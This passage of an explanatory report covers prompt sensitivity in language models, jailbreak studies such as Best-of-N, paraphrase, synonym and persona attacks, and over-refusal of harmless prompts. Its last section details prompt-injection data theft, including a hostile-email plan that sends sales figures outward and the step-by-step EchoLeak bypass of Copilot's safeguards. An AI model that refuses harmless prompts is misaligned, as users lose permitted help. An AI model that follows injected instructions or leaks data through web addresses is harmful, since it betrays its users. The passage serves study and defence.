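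Frequency alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had asked for "more complex words" in the rare versions, which came out about two school grades harder to read. In an example from their translation test, a movie became a "cinematic production". The study also tested whether models chose the right software tool, which is closer to planning, but with common wording each model made only three to seven more correct choices out of about 114, a difference that could easily be chance.

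*FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that every base model tested, meaning a model trained only to predict text, gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. This supports one part of the argument. But a model can assign a sentence a low probability and still understand it, so it remains a hypothesis that improbable requests lead to worse plans. General word frequency also can't explain why the household agents had trouble with "novel", which is a common word but wasn't the label they had practised with.

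### Reasoning models and famous puzzles

Developers also train reasoning models to solve problems, which might make the models less dependent on common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The preview did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

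Rare tasks had a weaker effect, which sometimes showed only in the amount of reasoning. o1 formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letter. On an easy task, a reasoning model can apparently make up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer. On a sorting task made harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

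Familiar wording can also make a model do worse. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving only maroon ones. The model o1 answered "yes", but it adapted the argument for the original puzzle and never described this pairing.

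The researchers simplified 97 puzzles like this. For 64 of them, they also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64 from the four strongest reasoning models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version in the famous wording | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
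| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |

Each of these models solved only three to seven more problems in the new setting. The improvement across all nine models in this comparison is more convincing. The new versions might also have been slightly clearer, since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them before the researchers checked them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Leading models were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but much worse on 149 variants with different answers, mostly because they gave the stock solution. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

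So common wording helps when the usual answer is correct and hurts when it isn't. A request that closely resembles a routine one can get the routine plan, even if one detail rules that plan out. These puzzle results come from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may well be smaller in current models.

### Paraphrases inside the network

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The model uses the final list to predict the next token. If two paraphrases produced nearly the same final list, the predictions would be nearly the same. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out how far the predictions could differ when the numbers don't match.

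Let h₀ and h₁ be the representations of two wordings at some layer, and let f(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular next token. The gradient g of f at h₀ is how quickly f changes as each number in h₀ changes.

1. Treat f as a straight line near h₀, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. Then f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).
2. The product on the right equals ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ, where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the two arrows.
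3. A cosine is never below −1 or above 1, so, to the accuracy of step 1, |f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The change in log probability is thus at most the size of the gradient times the distance between the representations. If the gradient has a size of 0.05 and the distance is 20, the log probability can change by at most 1, so rewording could multiply or divide the token's probability by up to about 2.7. A probability of 30% could rise to 82% or fall to 11%. It could also stay at 30% if the representations differ only in directions that don't affect that token.

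Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models, mostly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. By contrast, in an image classifier they trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models scatter paraphrases instead of clustering them as they should.

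The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair. The classifier's representations were scaled to a length of 1 before the distance was measured, which limits the distance to 2, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled representations. Representations in language models tend to get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between any two prompts. A better test of scattering would be whether paraphrases end up further apart relative to prompts with different meanings.

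The final difference in log probability is the same whichever layer the bound comes from, so a bound that rises across layers doesn't mean that the effect of rewording is rising. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, so it is least reliable where the paraphrases are far apart.

Their intervention gives better evidence that the distance matters. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its representation at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and then ran the remaining layers. This makes the distance at that layer zero. The table shows the average difference in log probability for Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, and the factor by which the probability changes.

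| Where they replaced the representation | Difference in log probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Sensitivity fell in all 11 models, and it fell more when the replacement came later. Some reduction is almost inevitable, because the model finishes its computation using numbers copied from the other prompt. The experiment confirms that these representations carry much of the effect of wording, but it doesn't show why training leaves them different for different wordings. Copying them also isn't a practical remedy, because someone would first have to decide which wording to copy from.

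Part of the baseline difference may come from the format. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where the next token could be a line break instead of a letter. Such differences would help explain why Liu and Chu also found that, in nearly all the models, the template affected the next token's score more than the question did.

No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, and the measurements cover only the next token. A change in that token's probability might alter a plan completely or only replace "book" with "reserve".

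### How small differences add up

A long plan gives a small difference many chances to matter. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability δ, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

| Steps | 1% chance of error per step | 2% chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% |

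If an awkward wording raises the error rate from 1% to 2%, a test of single steps would need thousands of trials to detect it reliably. Over 50 steps, though, the chance of a flawless plan falls from 60.5% to 36.4%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − δ).

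For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 34 at 2%.

In their paper on the robot arm, Wu and colleagues instead write that the probability of making a mistake over T steps is of the order of δT². With an error rate δ of 1% and 50 steps, δT² is 25, but a probability can't exceed 1. The chance of at least one mistake is at most δT, or 50% in this case.

The expression does make sense as a count of steps. Their calculation begins with the sum

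δT + (1 − δ)δ(T − 1) + (1 − δ)²δ(T − 2) + …

Each term is the chance that the first mistake happens at a given step, multiplied by the number of steps from there to the end. If the robot never recovers, the sum is the average number of steps it gets wrong. For 50 steps, the sum is about 10.9 at a 1% error rate and 18.8 at 2%. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same sum for the expected loss over a task and caps it at the number of steps. Wu and colleagues are right that longer tasks are more exposed to changes in wording, but the expected damage, not the probability of a mistake, can grow with the square of the length.

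### When mistakes aren't independent

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or other knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

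The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. A model that predicts likely text may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. This tendency can't cause the first error, but it makes recovery less likely afterwards.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers involves no choices, so this result is a poor guide to how long a plan with decisions could be.

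Malek and colleagues tested models on something closer to a real plan, an itinerary on a map of 20 cities. When the number of cities to visit rose from five to eight, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 55% to 5% and o1's from 100% to 75%, even with five attempts at each problem. The models typically tried a few routes and then declared the task impossible, or invented details that satisfied the constraints, so an accumulation of small mistakes probably wasn't the main cause.

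Checking and replanning also break the assumption that errors are independent, usually for the better. An agent that looks at the result of each action can notice a mistake and plan again, so one bad step doesn't have to ruin the task. Suppose it repairs 90% of its mistakes. Error rates of 1% and 2% per step then become 0.1% and 0.2%, and the chance that an unrepaired mistake remains after 50 steps is 4.9% or 9.5%. The awkward wording now raises that chance by less than five percentage points instead of 24. Repair is only possible for actions the agent can undo, which excludes sending an email.

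It also works only if the check can detect the mistake. Maria's assistant might book noon because it read her deadline as the latest starting time. If it opens the calendar and compares the booking with its own reading of her request, the booking will seem correct. A misreading like this affects every later step and check, so it can ruin a three-step plan as easily as a fifty-step one. To catch the mistake, the assistant would have to reread Maria's message or ask her whether the meeting has to start or finish by noon.

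## Is jailbreaking the same weakness as sensitivity to wording?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. A refusal should be invariant to wording, just as a booking should. If Maria's assistant won't reveal Tom's private appointments when she asks one way, it should refuse however she asks. If a jailbreak is only a wording for which this fails, the same defect lets Maria get Tom's appointments on her tenth attempt and puts her meeting at the wrong hour. The only difference would be that she was looking for the defect when she asked for Tom's appointments.

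Researchers can test this argument. If it is right, small changes to the text of a forbidden request should sometimes turn a refusal into an answer, and should do so more often than repeating the request unchanged.

### Ten thousand small alterations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests from a public test set and randomly changed the letters and capitalisation of each one, leaving it readable. They sent a model one altered version after another until it gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries, and they checked the apparent successes by hand. The models date from 2024, so the paper's success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

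Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in the original words. With altered versions, it gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%.

With so many tries, some would succeed even if wording had no effect, so the researchers also sent the original text 500 times. On three leading models, 500 altered versions succeeded on 24%, 56% and 68% of the requests, which was 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rate from repeating the original. (The paper seems to have swapped the names of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two results, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The altered versions also worked at temperature 0, where repeating the original achieved very little.

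The researchers then reran each successful prompt 100 times. The prompts worked again in 46% of the reruns on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the alterations had no effect, Claude's rate should have been close to the 0.6% for the original wording. But the successful prompts were still unreliable, usually failing more often than they worked. Some alterations therefore make a harmful answer more likely, but whether one appears in a given run still depends on random sampling.

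Hughes and colleagues found no pattern among the alterations that worked, but requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The content of a request therefore still matters a great deal, even when an attack changes only its surface form.

### Does success follow a power law?

The researchers fitted a curve to the attack success rate (ASR) after N tries:

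−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate its constants.

1. After 100 tries, −log(0.41) = 0.892.
2. After 10,000 tries, −log(0.78) = 0.248.
3. Dividing one by the other removes a and leaves 100^b = 0.892/0.248 = 3.59. So b = log(3.59)/log(100) = 1.28/4.61, or about 0.28.
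4. Putting b back into the formula gives a = 0.892 × 3.59, or about 3.2.

With these constants, the attack would succeed on about 88% of the requests after 100,000 tries but would need around a billion tries to reach 99%.

Hughes and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

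Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. In tests on small open models, the exponent for the failure rate (1 − ASR) rose from 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many tries cuts the failure rate by about 20% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

Some of that rise would appear even if the original formula were right, because it gives −log(ASR), not the failure rate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula implies a failure-rate exponent that starts near 0.04, reaches about 0.25 at 10,000 tries and then levels off at 0.28. The exponent in Biroli's data showed no sign of levelling off, so the two accounts still conflict.

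They differ over how many requests almost never succeed. Easy requests succeed within the first few tries, and after that the curve depends on the hard ones. A power law lasts only if there are many requests that almost never succeed. Biroli's data fit a distribution with fewer of them, so failures fall faster and faster.

Other researchers had reported that failures eventually drop exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Once only one request is left, and each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that another N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate a persistent attacker.

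Biroli's model also separates the effect of wording from chance. It gives the probability of a harmful answer as

p = e^(−α − η/T),

capped at 1, where α depends on the request, η depends on the particular alteration and T is the temperature. Suppose a request has an α of 2 and the temperature is 1. An alteration with an η of 0.5 succeeds 8.2% of the time, and one with an η of 4 succeeds 0.25% of the time. The request is the same, but one version of it is 33 times as likely to work.

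To check that η is a property of the altered prompt, Biroli predicted it from the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. The prediction accounted for 69% of the variation in η between alterations of the same request. This supports the idea that differences in η come from the altered prompt and not just from luck.

These results call for caution, partly because most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the words instead of changing the text, though a smaller test with altered letters gave a similar pattern. The main automatic judge was also poor. When it flagged one model's answers as harmful, people agreed only 14% of the time. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79% of the time, and again found no constant exponent.

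### The effect of a single word

Replacing one word with a synonym is closer to ordinary paraphrase than random misspelling is. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested such replacements on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The first tests used harmless requests that sound dangerous. Replacing the word most strongly linked to refusal lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a neutral word lowered it by 1 to 5. The safety filter that blocked Mystery Blocksworld may have been reacting to vocabulary in the same way. In harmful requests, the same kind of replacement lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points.

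To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers also added either a harm-related word or a neutral word to the same prompts and averaged the difference in the models' activations (the numbers they compute while processing a prompt). Adding this average difference to a model's activations made it refuse more. Subtracting 1.5 times the difference undid between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals that an irrelevant harm-related word had caused. So whether a model refuses depends partly on an internal signal that single words can raise or lower, whatever the request is about.

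But a model that stops refusing can still give an evasive or useless reply. When synonyms made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, the measured harmfulness of their responses rose by at most 0.04. Plain rewording is also limited because, for about a quarter of the harmful requests, no synonym kept the meaning without a harmful association.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied whole paraphrases in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They collected about 10,000 harmless prompts that sounded risky, including original requests and several paraphrases of each, and recorded which ones each of nine models refused. They compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, scoring how differently the model had processed them from its internal representations and word probabilities. They counted a score of at least 0.75 as severe inconsistency.

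| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average score | Refusals scoring 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, but their inconsistency rates differ a hundredfold. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties. That is plausible, but the hundredfold gap is misleading because the average scores are only 0.07 apart and one of them is close to the threshold.

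The score is also hard to interpret. A high value means that the model processed the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours very differently, which arguably makes the different decisions less contradictory. A count of how often the model refused some paraphrases in a group and accepted others would have been clearer. Because all the prompts were harmless and the researchers detected refusals by keyword, the study can't show whether a model with inconsistent refusals is easier to jailbreak.

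### Accidents of training

If jailbreaks exploit accidental quirks in how a model handles text, two models with the same training should have different weak spots. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 small models. They trained three models on each of 25 sets of data, varying only the random choices made during training. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

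The researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal. Two copies that shared their original training were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained separately on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data.

Random events early in training had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than the order of the safety examples did. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on a separately trained model in only 27% of comparisons. Nobody intended a template to work on one model and fail on another, so these differences look a lot like ordinary prompt sensitivity.

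But a correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different data is high. Most of the pattern was common to all the models, so much of what makes a jailbreak work is not accidental. Many of the templates also add a whole scenario around the request, which is more than a change of wording. Chang and colleagues counted any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, so their figures don't show how many answers were useful to an attacker.

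### Any wrong plan, or one forbidden answer

In their study of the robot arm, Wu and colleagues argue that disrupting a robot is fundamentally different from jailbreaking a chatbot. To disrupt a robot, an attacker needs an instruction close to the original that makes the correct actions unlikely, whichever wrong action results, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to make one particular output likely. They conclude that plain paraphrasing "never" works as a jailbreak.

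Their own experiments can't support that conclusion, because they covered only the robot model VIMA and included no jailbreaks. Better evidence comes from Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*. They had GPT-4o write about 1,000 paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests, without telling it to look for a jailbreak. For each request, they also produced about 1,000 natural questions asking for related information. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one try produced a harmful answer.

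| Model | Asked once | Same text 100 times | 1,000 paraphrases | 1,000 related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 67 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 2 | 53 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 3 | 68 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 40 | 92 | 99 |

"Never" is clearly wrong. The table compares 100 repeats with 1,000 paraphrases, which favours the paraphrases, but the extra attempts don't explain a gap this large. On GPT-4o, at least ten of the 1,000 paraphrases worked for 38% of the requests, and at least 100 worked for 6%. Those figures imply that 100 randomly chosen paraphrases would have succeeded on about 30% of the requests or more, compared with 3% for 100 repeats of the original.

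Some of the paraphrases may have drifted from the original meaning. GPT-4o was told to write "diverse" questions, and in a test on GPT-3.5, the attack became less successful as the questions became more similar to the original. A language model also judged the answers, and with 1,000 tries per request, even a rare mistake by the judge could add a false success. Still, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that Gemma-4-31B answered 1.9% of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 52.6% when the same intent was worded indirectly.

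A weaker version of the argument by Wu and colleagues holds up. It is much easier to find by chance a wording that causes some error than one that produces a particular answer. Restructuring a single instruction made VIMA fail more than a fifth of the time on the container task. On average, about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases of each request worked on GPT-4o, so one chosen at random would work about 2% of the time. A jailbreaker overcomes this low success rate by trying many wordings.

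The contrast also depends more on the attacker's goal than on the type of machine. A jailbreaker needs an answer that contains the forbidden information, but it can be in any wording, and Hughes and colleagues counted even incomplete answers as successes. Someone who wants a robot to carry a particular object to a particular place also needs a specific output.

The related questions are better evidence that jailbreaking involves a second weakness. Under a stricter test, which required a harmful answer in at least three of four runs, related questions succeeded on 82% of the requests with GPT-4, and paraphrases on 41%. A related question asks for something different from the original request, so to refuse it, a model has to recognise that it leads to the same harm. A model that treated all paraphrases alike could still fail to do that.

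On GPT-3.5, however, more paraphrases than related questions worked, an average of 264 per request compared with 123. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that safety training included requests like these for the newer models but not for the older ones. That would explain why almost any change worked on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4o resisted paraphrases relatively well but was weaker against questions that went beyond them.

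### What a persona changes

Text that has nothing to do with a forbidden request can also affect whether a jailbreak works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks with three published methods and sent them to seven open models. They then sent the unchanged jailbreaks again with a personality description added to the system prompt. The descriptions were based on the five traits that psychologists commonly use, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

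In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality made the jailbreaks more successful. In the most extreme case, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. But with another method, one personality reduced the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe, and none of them made a model answer a harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

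The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase each personality description ten times, and tested the paraphrases on Llama 2 13B with one of the methods. Without a personality description, 14% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

| Personality | Success with original description | Average over ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
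| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |

The order of the personalities stayed the same, and the choice of personality accounted for about 73% of the variance among the paraphrases. So the meaning of the description mattered more than its wording. But wording still had an effect. All five averages are 6 to 17 points higher than the results for the original descriptions, which the 73% figure doesn't include. The temperature was 0, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the increase. Perhaps something about GPT-4o's writing style made the model more vulnerable.

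Giving a model a different personality changes its instructions rather than just their wording, so most of this effect isn't prompt sensitivity. It is still a failure of invariance, because a cheerful assistant should be no more willing to help with a crime than a gloomy one. Prompt sensitivity is one such failure, and jailbreaks can exploit others.

Wording and personality may still act on the same part of the model. Park and colleagues found a direction in the internal numbers of Llama 2 13B that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The model's average position along that direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rates for the different personalities. That figure rests on only six conditions, and the correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the same direction to ordinary role descriptions shared online. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they didn't change the internal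 numbers to test whether the model's behavior would change too. If both effects work through one internal signal, though, making a model steadier under paraphrase might leave it just as sensitive to personality.

### When the forbidden output is a plan

A jailbreak of a chatbot only has to produce text, but a jailbreak of a robot has to produce a plan that the robot can carry out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that the plan must consist of valid commands that suit the robot's software and physical limits. Common text jailbreaks often fail to produce such a plan. The model agrees to the request, but its plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist.

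The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(forbidden plan works) = P(model doesn't refuse) × P(plan is valid, if it doesn't refuse).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot fails to refuse a harmful request 5% of the time, and that 90% of the plans it then produces are valid. An attack would succeed 4.5% of the time. Suppose a strange wording makes the robot fail to refuse 40% of the time, but only half of its plans are then valid. The attack would succeed 20% of the time. If only a tenth of the plans were valid, it would succeed 4% of the time, slightly less often than with the original wording. Sensitivity to wording can therefore help an attacker avoid a refusal but also spoil the plan the attacker wanted.

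The survey also describes robots whose language model refused a command in words but still wrote out the actions to carry it out. Someone who read only the reply would record a refusal, even if the robot then performed those actions.

Whether a command to a robot is harmful often depends on the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of an order to move forward, which is safe in an open space but dangerous near a cliff or a person. A robot could respond to every paraphrase of that order in the same way and still be unsafe if it is not sensitive enough to its surroundings to tell when it should not obey.

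### Why a steady model can still be easy to jailbreak

The most direct test would check whether models that perform well despite ordinary rewording are also harder to jailbreak. No published study seems to have measured both on the same models. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They changed single words in harmless and harmful requests to the same eight models, but in both cases they measured refusals, not how well the models did permitted tasks such as booking a room.

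Such a comparison could easily mislead, because ordinary tests mostly measure how a model responds to typical wordings, while a jailbreak needs only one wording that works. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 999 of every 1,000 wordings. A test with 20 random wordings would find no failure 98% of the time, so the model would usually seem insensitive to wording. An attacker who tried 1,000 random wordings would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked. If the model failed at the same rate on bookings, Maria would probably never notice a problem.

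GPT-4o lost only about six percentage points when Gupta made a set of office tasks messier, which suggests a fairly steady model, yet Hughes and colleagues jailbroke it on 89% of their requests with enough tries. Researchers who compared models only on their average loss from rewording could therefore find little connection with jailbreaking, even if both problems came from the same weakness. They could also find a correlation without a shared weakness, since more capable models may do better on both tests simply because their developers put more work into everything.

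A fair comparison would apply the same kinds of rewording to permitted and forbidden tasks, with the same number of tries, and report the worst wording as well as the average. It would compare models of similar ability, preferably including several training runs of the same model, since Chang and colleagues found that weak spots differ between runs. It would count harmful answers or completed plans as well as missing refusals. It would also score related questions and personas separately, because a model could handle every paraphrase correctly and still be vulnerable to both.

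## How does injected text make an agent give away restricted data?

Maria's assistant could refuse every wording of her request for Tom's private appointments and still send the sales figures to a stranger. To refuse Maria, it has to recognise that her request is forbidden. But Maria could properly ask it to send the sales figures, so when a stranger's email makes the same request, the assistant has to notice that it came from someone with no right to make it.

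### Where the restricted data is

A model can give away its hidden instructions, text it memorised in training, or files and messages that it reaches through tools.

Hidden instructions are in the prompt whenever the model runs, so a user can sometimes get the model to repeat them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Perez and Ribeiro identified this attack, which is called prompt leaking. It usually does little harm unless a developer has put something like a password in the instructions.

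Memorised text is part of the model, so file permissions don't protect it. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can try to extract it. But an attacker can only extract what was in the training data this way, and that normally wouldn't include last week's sales figures.

Files and messages are the most attractive target for a thief because they are current and specific to one person or company. An agent usually has the same access as its user, so an outsider who can't log in to the systems at Maria's company may still use her access by getting her assistant to read text the outsider wrote. The rest of this section is about that kind of theft.

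### Why a model can mistake an email for an order

The system prompt, Maria's message and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can add markers to show where the email starts and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the text between them differently only because it learned to from examples. The email also has to influence the model's output, or the assistant couldn't summarise it.

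Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a badly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it must never treat as an instruction.

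Whether a model should follow instructions in a piece of text depends on what the user asked for, so even a perfect label for each piece of text wouldn't be enough to decide. If Maria writes, "Do what Tom asks in his email," the assistant should follow the instructions in the email, but if she asks for a summary, it should treat them only as information. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming email would stop the assistant from doing much of its job.

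Agents are vulnerable to injected text because they use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'", according to Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security. In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), he compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. Some newer models follow injected instructions much less often than this comparison suggests. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted instructions in product listings to make shopping agents promote a product. Recent Opus models from Anthropic followed the instructions in 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, while Grok models from xAI followed them in 52% and 59%.

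Models can therefore learn to discount instructions from the wrong source, but not always reliably. In one trial of another test, the premium version of Google's consumer assistant recognised a sentence planted in a page as a test of prompt injection and refused to act on it. In 12 other trials with the same page, it acted on the sentence 11 times.

### Three conditions for theft

An agent that mistakes an email for an order can't leak much if it has nothing private to send or nowhere to send it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

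1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can communicate with the outside world.

Maria's assistant meets all three. She has asked it to find Tom's last email about Thursday's meeting and tell her what he wrote. The table shows the assistant's plan with and without the outsider's email, which contains a request for the sales figures.

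| Plan without the hostile email | Plan after reading the hostile email |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for messages about Thursday | Search the mailbox for messages about Thursday |
| Open the matching emails | Open the matching emails, including the outsider's |
| | **Added:** find the latest sales figures on the shared drive |
| | **Added:** open the file |
| | **Added:** email the figures to the outside address (**the data leaves here**) |
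| Pick out Tom's latest message | Pick out Tom's latest message |
| Tell Maria what Tom wrote | Tell Maria what Tom wrote |

Maria gets the same correct answer from both plans, so a test that checked only the answer would count both as successes. But one of the plans gives the company's figures to a stranger.

Injected text needs to add fewer steps if the data is already in the prompt. If Maria had been discussing the sales figures earlier in the same conversation, the assistant could have skipped the search and just sent them. Restricting which files an agent can open therefore doesn't protect data it has already read for a good reason.

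An agent can leak data through a web address as well as by email. When a program opens a web address, it sends that address to the site's server, which usually keeps a record. If an agent adds private data to the end of the address, the server's owner can read it there. The same happens when a program loads an image from such an address or the user clicks a link to it.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web agent Operator in February 2025. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. Such fixes are harder when users combine tools from different companies. If Maria adds a web browser from one company to an email tool from another, neither company may know that her assistant now meets all three conditions.

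The conditions are specific to data theft. An agent with no private data could still delete a file or buy the wrong product because of hostile text.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim found that they could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account:

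1. The outsider's email arrives. Microsoft has a classifier that looks for prompt injections, but it doesn't flag the email, whose instructions seem to be meant for the human recipient.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot searches for relevant material and adds part of the hostile email to its prompt, along with genuine company documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's web address contains the most sensitive information in the prompt.
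4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had two more safeguards. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some types of link. The other blocked images from unapproved websites, but one of the approved sites would pass a request on to an outside server.

Anything in Copilot's prompt was at risk, including the conversation so far and any emails, files or Teams messages it had retrieved. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click a link. Goldman reports that Copilot scanned emails in the background, but in the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral, the employee has to ask Copilot a question before the attack can work.

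Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems in May and finished the fix that month, before Aim published its findings in June. Customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none, but outsiders would find this hard to confirm. The email included an instruction not to cite it as a source, so a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

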